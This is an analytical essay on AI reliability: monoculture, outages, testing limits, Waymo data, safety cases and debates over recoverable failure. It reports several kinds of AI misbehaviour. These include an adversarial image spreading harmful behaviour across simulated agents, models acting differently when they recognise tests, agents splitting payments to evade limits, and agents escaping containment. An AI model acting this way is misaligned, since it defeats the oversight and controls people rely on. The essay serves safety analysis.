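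Kim and colleagues' simulations give some support to both sides. In a market with 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen language model and interviewing its top quarter of applicants, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had picked its interviewees independently at random, the figure would have been 0.3 per cent. But some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable for the job. In simulations where firms competed to fill a fixed number of jobs, hired applicants got jobs they liked better if all firms used the same model, because the favourites received several offers and could choose. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studied the overall welfare loss in another model of hiring and concluded that monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk there.

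Hedden and Raghavan accept that many independent judgements together contain more information than one. They suggest combining several algorithms into a single shared one, though they are unsure whether this is practical. Judging by the voting results, combining today's language models would probably bring only a modest gain.

The reply about exclusion also depends on people competing for a fixed number of places, which patients seeking a diagnosis don't do. If every hospital's model misses the same rare disease, a patient gains nothing from a second opinion, and no other patient benefits from the mistake.

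### How errors spread between AI agents

Models can make the same error without communicating. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found that trading models agreed even when asked separately. It also cites research in which models that debated one another converged on a shared bias once their tendency to conform passed a threshold.

In 2024, Xiangming Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million AI agents that chatted in pairs and exchanged images. They gave one agent an image designed to make it behave harmfully and pass the image on. Within about 30 rounds of chat, nearly all the agents were infected. The agents all used the same model, so an image that worked on one could work on the rest.

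That was a deliberate attack, and ordinary mistakes probably spread less easily. In another 2024 study, Jen-tse Huang and colleagues put one error-prone agent into small teams working on tasks such as programming and translation. Performance fell in every kind of team, but least in those where one agent supervised two others that also talked to each other. So how far an error spreads depends on who checks whose work as well as on the models.

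### When AI and infrastructure depend on each other

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, warns that AI is becoming essential to running power grids, transport and communications. AI in turn needs data centres, which need power, water and telecommunications.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare this to a power cut that disrupts the internet and so causes further power cuts. In their hypothetical example, an AI system controls the water supply that cools data centres. If the system failed, the data centres might have to shut down. If the water company's own AI ran in one of them, the company's staff would have to restore the supply without it.

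The loop closes only if the water company depends on that particular data centre and has no other way to run its pumps. It can avoid this by running its control software on site and keeping staff who can operate the pumps by hand. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human workers over time, leaving fewer chances for people to step in. If so, companies could lose their manual controls as their need for them grows.

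### Outages at AI providers

On 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed a new monitoring service that overloaded the software managing its servers. ChatGPT and the interface that other companies' programs use to reach OpenAI's models were down or unreliable for more than four hours. Any product that relied only on that interface lost its AI functions. About two weeks later, a power failure at a cloud provider's data centre disrupted the same services for several hours.

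A second AI supplier doesn't always protect an organisation from outages. On 18 November 2025, a faulty file crashed servers at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. Many people could reach neither ChatGPT nor Anthropic's Claude, so a business that paid for one as a backup for the other could have lost both. Customers who switch providers during an outage can also overload the second one. Some journalists suspected this had happened when ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity all had trouble on the same morning in June 2024, but the only evidence was the timing.

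AI services can also fail because of faults in ordinary software. Microsoft lists its AI assistant Copilot among the services disrupted in the email outage of November 2026.

These outages were mostly just an inconvenience because people could postpone the work or do it themselves. The same four-hour outage would matter much more to a hospital that had stopped training its staff to work without AI.

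### The outages of 12–17 November 2026

The Microsoft outage was the first of several in the United States that week. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) lists six, with the explanations the organisations gave. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) adds a seventh, on the internal network that the National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified information.

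Officials suggested a connection. AI tools had made security flaws in software much easier to find, so companies were installing more patches to fix them, and doing so faster. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said companies were patching on a "much larger scale". Secretary of State Marco Rubio said this was sometimes causing short-term disruption.

The table compares this suggestion with the published causes.

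| Date | Organisation | Published cause | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | A defect in a July update, exposed by heavy load | Poorly: an update was at fault, but it was months old |
| 13 November | Workday (business software) | An unintended link between its disaster-recovery system and its live databases | No sign of it |
| 13 November | FAA | A badly installed router, according to the agency's preliminary finding | No |
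| 16 November | United Airlines | None given | Unknown |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in its own hardware systems | Possibly |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update | Possibly, if it was a security patch |
| 17 November | NSA | Patches for a flaw in PHP, a programming language, according to Clayton | Yes |

The NSA case fits best, but it rests on Clayton's statement in Price and Claman (2026), *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages*. Deutscher reports that officials had not specified a cause. For the two largest disruptions, at Microsoft and the FAA, the published explanations cite other causes. Planned maintenance had reduced Microsoft's capacity, and that maintenance may have included patching, but so far that is speculation.

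Clayton also told Congress that nothing indicated the outages were related, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). This is compatible with the patching hypothesis, because companies under the same pressure can install different patches. Their systems would then fail more often than before, but for different technical reasons.

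The Straits Times reports that Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 security flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month a year earlier. If each flaw needed its own patch and one patch in 1,000 caused an outage, 60 patches a month would cause an outage about every 17 months, and 1,200 would cause more than one a month. The danger is probably smaller than this, because a single update can fix hundreds of flaws. But each patch may be riskier if companies rush it. Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells security testing, says that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing.

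Companies can probably delay many patches until they have tested them properly. Of about 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or 1.4 per cent, though that count will miss some attacks.

In Lichtenberg (2026), *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, the cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth warns of a coming "vulnpocalypse". The November outages are weak evidence for this. A few unrelated failures can happen in the same week by chance, and once the first ones made headlines, journalists were more likely to report the rest. It would be more informative to count outages over several months and record how many began with a security patch, and how soon after the patch was released.

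### Fixing a fault once for everyone

A shared system can also make faults easier to find and fix. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination in hiring may be easier to detect when one algorithm produces all the rankings than when outcomes depend on interactions between many algorithms. The developer of a shared model can then correct the fault for every user at once, as aircraft makers do when they change every plane of the same type.

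But a bad update can reach everyone just as quickly. Developers usually guard against this by releasing an update to a few users first, but that didn't reveal Microsoft's defect. Keeping some servers on the previous version for longer would limit the damage from such a defect, though those servers would have to wait for the update's fixes.

AI can also find faults before they cause a failure. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official who now works for a venture capital firm, says AI helps companies find ten times more vulnerabilities and is more useful to defenders than to attackers. Companies can patch these flaws before attackers use them, so a fair account of AI-driven patching has to weigh the outages it causes against the attacks it prevents. The prevented attacks are much harder to count because nobody sees them.

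Most of this evidence concerns security flaws, which do harm when an attacker exploits them, whereas heavy use on one afternoon was enough to trigger Microsoft's defect. The company could test whether AI would have caught the defect by giving a model the July update and the load-test results, without revealing what went wrong, and asking it to look for conditions that would make the servers fail.

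## What evidence would justify relying on an advanced AI system?

The most direct evidence is a record of tests. Suppose a company gives an AI agent n refund requests, chosen at random from the kind it will have to handle, and the agent gets them all right. If it fails independently on each request with probability p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so the company can say with 95 per cent confidence that:

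failure rate < 3/n

If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. At that rate, an agent that handles 200 requests a day could still get one wrong about every five days. A single failure during the trials would have weakened the evidence without making it worthless, since the upper limit on the failure rate would have risen to about 1 in 640.

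For many office tasks, a few thousand trials are easy to run and this result is sufficient, but systems whose failures kill people need much stronger evidence.

### Why tests can't establish very low failure rates

Aircraft designers may want flight software to have at most a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long engineers would have to test software that good. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

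Engineers fix the faults they find during testing, so a program improves, but bugs that rarely cause failures take a long time to find. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after programmers had removed one bug to under 0.1 per cent after they had removed six. If that trend continued, they would reach the one-in-a-billion target after removing 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

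Engineers could also have three separately written programs vote. If each fails once in a million runs and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together in only about 3 of every trillion runs. But no feasible test can show that the failures are independent. In Butler and Finelli's example, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures happen once in 10 million hours, over 300 times as often as they would if the failures were independent. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than they would expect from independent failures.

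Testing works better for a system that makes few decisions, if testers can run it quickly. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing could be enough even for the one-in-a-billion target. An AI system that makes one investment decision a day would be similar, since developers can run thousands of copies at once. But someone has to judge whether each answer is right, and for difficult questions that can take much longer than producing the answer.

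Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that engineers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" claims about software. By a rule of thumb from Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, if we know only that a system has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours is about t/(t + s). A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of lasting a second year, and 99 per cent confidence in the coming week requires 99 failure-free weeks. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, but with the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

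### When the system or its surroundings change

These calculations assume that the chance of failure stays the same. Butler and Finelli point out that if it varies, testers have to measure it separately for each set of conditions, which takes even longer.

A good record can also belong to a slightly different system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing defended a new subsystem in the 737 MAX by telling regulators that it had performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, which contributed to the two crashes.

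AI developers change their models often, and even narrow retraining can have broad effects. Suppose 1 update in 50 makes an agent much less reliable. Until someone tests the new version, its users face a 2 per cent chance that the update was a bad one, no matter how many trials the old version passed.

An AI model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could often tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, though not as well as people could. If a model is more careful during tests, the 3/n limit applies only to situations that look like tests.

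### What 271 million driverless miles show

Driverless cars probably have the best safety record of any AI system that could easily kill someone. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the rate on American roads, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate would require around 96 deaths.

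By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is almost the distance Kalra and Paddock required, but their test also requires that there be no deaths. At least two people died in 2025 in crashes that involved a Waymo. In one, a speeding car hit an empty, stationary Waymo and several other vehicles, and in the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo. At the national death rate, we would expect about three deaths over that distance, so the record is too short to show whether the cars prevent deaths.

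The evidence about injuries is much better. The table gives approximate numbers of crashes, calculated from figures that Waymo published in September 2026.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
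| Injury when one vehicle ran into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Luck can't plausibly explain 3 serious crashes instead of 58, but an unfair comparison might explain part of the difference. Waymo raised the human figure for injury crashes on the assumption that 32 per cent are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, the 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the company's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, which leaves fewer people inside who could be injured. But this doesn't explain why the cars injured so few pedestrians or why airbags deployed so much less often. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed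 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

In November 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. Three had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries, then paused freeway rides in all its markets. It had already halted them in California once that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

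The ban is consistent with the injury figures, because Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. Millions of miles on city streets are weak evidence about safety in a freeway work zone at night. The incidents also don't show that the cars are worse than people on freeways, since human drivers enter closures too, and a fair comparison would need both rates per mile. But the three cars on Route 101 ran the same company's software, so they probably made the same error, and a larger fleet would repeat it more often. Proving safety by mileage would also take longer on freeways, because American interstates have roughly half the average death rate. Kalra and Paddock's test would require more than 500 million freeway miles without a death.

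Waymo's safety record combines results from many versions of its software, so it doesn't show how safe any single version is. But the record suggests that the company's updates have not made city driving much more dangerous so far, which is useful evidence about how well Waymo checks them.

Driving is also an unusually easy case. Crashes are hard to miss, human drivers provide a benchmark, and even a bad crash harms only a few people. An AI agent with access to a company's computers may do hundreds of kinds of work, fail without anyone noticing, and occasionally make a mistake far more damaging than usual, so its users also need other kinds of evidence.

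### Looking for hazards in advance

STPA, Leveson's method for finding dangerous control actions, doesn't need a failure rate. Suppose a company lets an AI agent install security patches and wants to ensure that a bad patch never disables most of its servers at once. The agent could violate this constraint by installing a patch that nobody has tested under heavy load, or by restarting servers while maintenance has reduced capacity. It could also stop halfway and leave servers running incompatible versions. The analyst asks what could cause each action, such as an out-of-date count of spare servers, and then looks for a control. For instance, separate software could prevent the agent from changing more than a tenth of the servers in a day.

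This kind of analysis can find accidents in which every part works as specified. Tests of the model alone would miss them. The analyst doesn't have to know why a neural network might choose a dangerous action, only that it could. But someone has to list the possible actions, which is feasible for an agent that can only install and remove patches but hopeless for one that can run any command on any machine.

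Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, recommends STPA for risks that arise from feedback and interaction. Kroll and colleagues also find Leveson's approach promising, but leave open whether it works for systems that learn from examples instead of following a written specification. They warn that people may assume a system is safe because it has passed a detailed analysis.

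Perrow's objection to safety devices applies here too, because every added control is another part that can fail. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. Kroll and colleagues agree with Leveson, who accepts new controls if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking them against it. She prefers to redesign the system to remove the hazard, which can reduce complexity as well as risk. In the example, the company could run its most important services on servers that the agent can't reach.

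### Safety cases

A safety case, or assurance case, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The organisation making the case divides its main claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each and can assign people to challenge them.

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments that an AI developer could make: that its system cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. Tests can support the claim of inability fairly directly, but that claim stops holding as models improve. The argument about controls can succeed even if the model is untrustworthy, as long as capable testers have tried hard to defeat the controls and failed. Trustworthiness is harder to show, because a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere. Relying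 on AI advisers raises the same problem, because someone has to show that the advisers are trustworthy.

Safety cases help against the gradual drift that Vaughan found at NASA, because people write down their assumptions and others can notice when these stop being true. But a safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Two years earlier, the contractor BAE Systems had presented its work on a safety case for the Nimrod as complete. The official review found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for more than thirty years.

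Appointing an official critic doesn't necessarily solve this. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent wasn't sincere. They argue that critics need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions. A regulator reading an AI company's safety case could therefore ask when a critic last delayed a release.

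### Near-misses and staged releases

Near-misses are more common than accidents, so an organisation can learn from them sooner. American pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and those who do can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. Similar reports about AI systems could reveal latent defects before they cause serious harm.

Small failures are a poor guide to large ones if the two have different causes. BP took a falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe. In 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and an independent panel concluded that slips and falls had been little help in judging the risk of explosions. Similarly, a chatbot's wrong answers may be weak evidence of how likely an agent is to sabotage its users' work. Reporting small failures also creates work, because someone has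 to find the few important reports among thousands. A rise in the number of reports may only mean that people have become more honest.

In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a few users first, so a defect does less damage before someone finds it. Suppose 1 per cent of users give an agent a million tasks in a month and report no serious failures. The failure rate is then probably below 3 in a million, but if everyone uses the agent and gives it 100 million tasks a month, it could still fail seriously 300 times in that month. A small release also can't reveal faults that appear only under full load, as Microsoft discovered, or when many agents interact. During a staged release, engineers have to maintain two versions and make sure they work together.

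Staging is useful only if the developer is willing to stop. Large websites often give each service an "error budget". A service that promises to be available 99.9 per cent of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, its engineers can delay new features. Kroll and colleagues think this works because managers commit themselves before they are under pressure to launch. Managers can usually overrule the limit, they note, though the process is designed to discourage this. AI developers could similarly commit to a maximum number of unauthorised actions by a system, but they would have an incentive to define such actions narrowly.

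### Limiting what a failure can do

We need less evidence to justify relying on a system that can do less harm. After 3,000 clean trials, the refund agent could still fail in up to 1 case in 1,000, or once every five days. If it can pay out at most $100 at a time, the expected loss is at most $20 a day. If it can pay out $1 million, the expected loss could be as high as $200,000 a day, and showing that it is no more than $20 would take 30 million clean trials.

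Limits on authority loosen the coupling between a mistake and its consequences, but they add rules that an agent can get around, for example by splitting a large payment into many small ones. Companies often require a person to approve large payments. This is weak protection if the person has little time or information, or has grown complacent. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's software had failed to recognise her correctly, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues apply Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" to such cases, because a person takes the blame when a whole system fails.

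A fallback that works differently from the main system, such as a manual pump or a simpler program, protects against common-cause failure. An organisation can't prove by testing that two AI models will fail independently, so a fallback that doesn't use AI is safer. However, the fallback needs maintenance, and the switch between the two systems can fail.

Drills without the AI system keep people's skills from fading and show whether the fallback works. Some software companies deliberately cause failures in their live systems to practise recovery. But drills carry risks. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of its emergency power supply. The authorities had delayed the test for many hours to keep electricity flowing to factories, so the night shift had to run it with the reactor in a dangerous state they didn't recognise. A hospital rehearsing an AI outage should therefore choose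 a quiet day and be ready to stop the drill.

All these measures cost less if they are taken before people depend on a system. American utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have been exposed to cyberattacks ever since. Pendleton and colleagues compare AI to the internet and want operators of critical infrastructure to build in resilience now, while the money going into AI can pay for it.

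### Will there be a second try?

We can learn from failures only if we survive them, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that we will. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if its capabilities improve quickly. They expect that systems will have to prove themselves in less important jobs, where dangerous faults would show up, before anyone trusts them with important ones. They recommend resilience, including stronger defences against cyberattacks and better incident reporting. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few developers, partly because everyone would then depend on the same few models.

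Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the decisive AI failure will leave nobody alive to learn from it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to overpower them, but their methods have to work once it is strong enough to do so. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't retrieve after launch. In 1982 NASA permanently lost contact with its Viking 1 lander on Mars after sending a faulty command that apparently misdirected the lander's antenna.

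Yudkowsky and Soares also compare AI to nuclear reactors, where the margin for error is small and events can happen too fast for people to respond. A reactor running steadily is a branching process with λ equal to 1, since each fission causes one more on average. If λ rises slightly above 1, the power grows slowly enough to control, because some of the neutrons that keep the reaction going appear only after a delay of seconds. Above about 1.0065 in a uranium reactor, the reaction can grow without these delayed neutrons, and the power can multiply many times within a second. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international ban on developing superhuman AI.

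The comparisons with nuclear reactors and space missions both include successes. The first reactor, in 1942, behaved much as Enrico Fermi had calculated, and in 2012 NASA landed the Curiosity rover on Mars with a method it could not fully test on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that those engineers understood the physics, while nobody can explain what most of a neural network's weights do. That is a good reason to expect failures, but it doesn't show that we would be unable to recover from one. Reactor designers learned a great deal from the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. For a failure to be unrecoverable, an AI would also have to pursue aims that conflict with ours and be able to stop us from correcting it.

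Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence that an AI system could cause a disaster does not show that the disaster would spread, that every attempt to stop it would fail, or that humanity couldn't recover. An argument that AI could cause human extinction has to explain why people scattered across the world could not survive or adapt. They also describe a slower danger, in which people hand over more and more decisions until they have no realistic way to take them back. Neither side's remedy fits this danger well, because there may be no obvious failure to learn from and no single moment when the safeguards have to work.

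A simple calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose we have to live through ten serious failures before we know how to make advanced AI safe, and each has a chance q of being unrecoverable. The chance of getting through all ten is:

(1 − q)¹⁰

The chance is 99 per cent if q is 0.1 per cent, 90 per cent if q is 1 per cent, and 11 per cent if q is 20 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor must assume that q stays very small as AI becomes more capable, and that organisations act on the warnings they get. Yudkowsky and Soares must assume that q jumps close to 100 per cent beyond some level of capability, and that developers will reach that level before they understand what they have built.

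Incidents so far don't settle whether developers can safely learn from failures as they go. When OpenAI's agents escaped containment in July 2026, people were able to investigate afterwards, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but the containment had failed, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. Developers could provide better evidence by predicting, before training each new model, which safeguards will still work and which old faults will stay fixed, and letting outsiders check. If the predictions fail more often as models improve, developers have less reason to count on a second try after a serious failure. If the predictions keep succeeding, that is evidence for learning as we go, though Yudkowsky and Soares could still object that every successful prediction concerned a model too weak to cause a failure we couldn't recover from.
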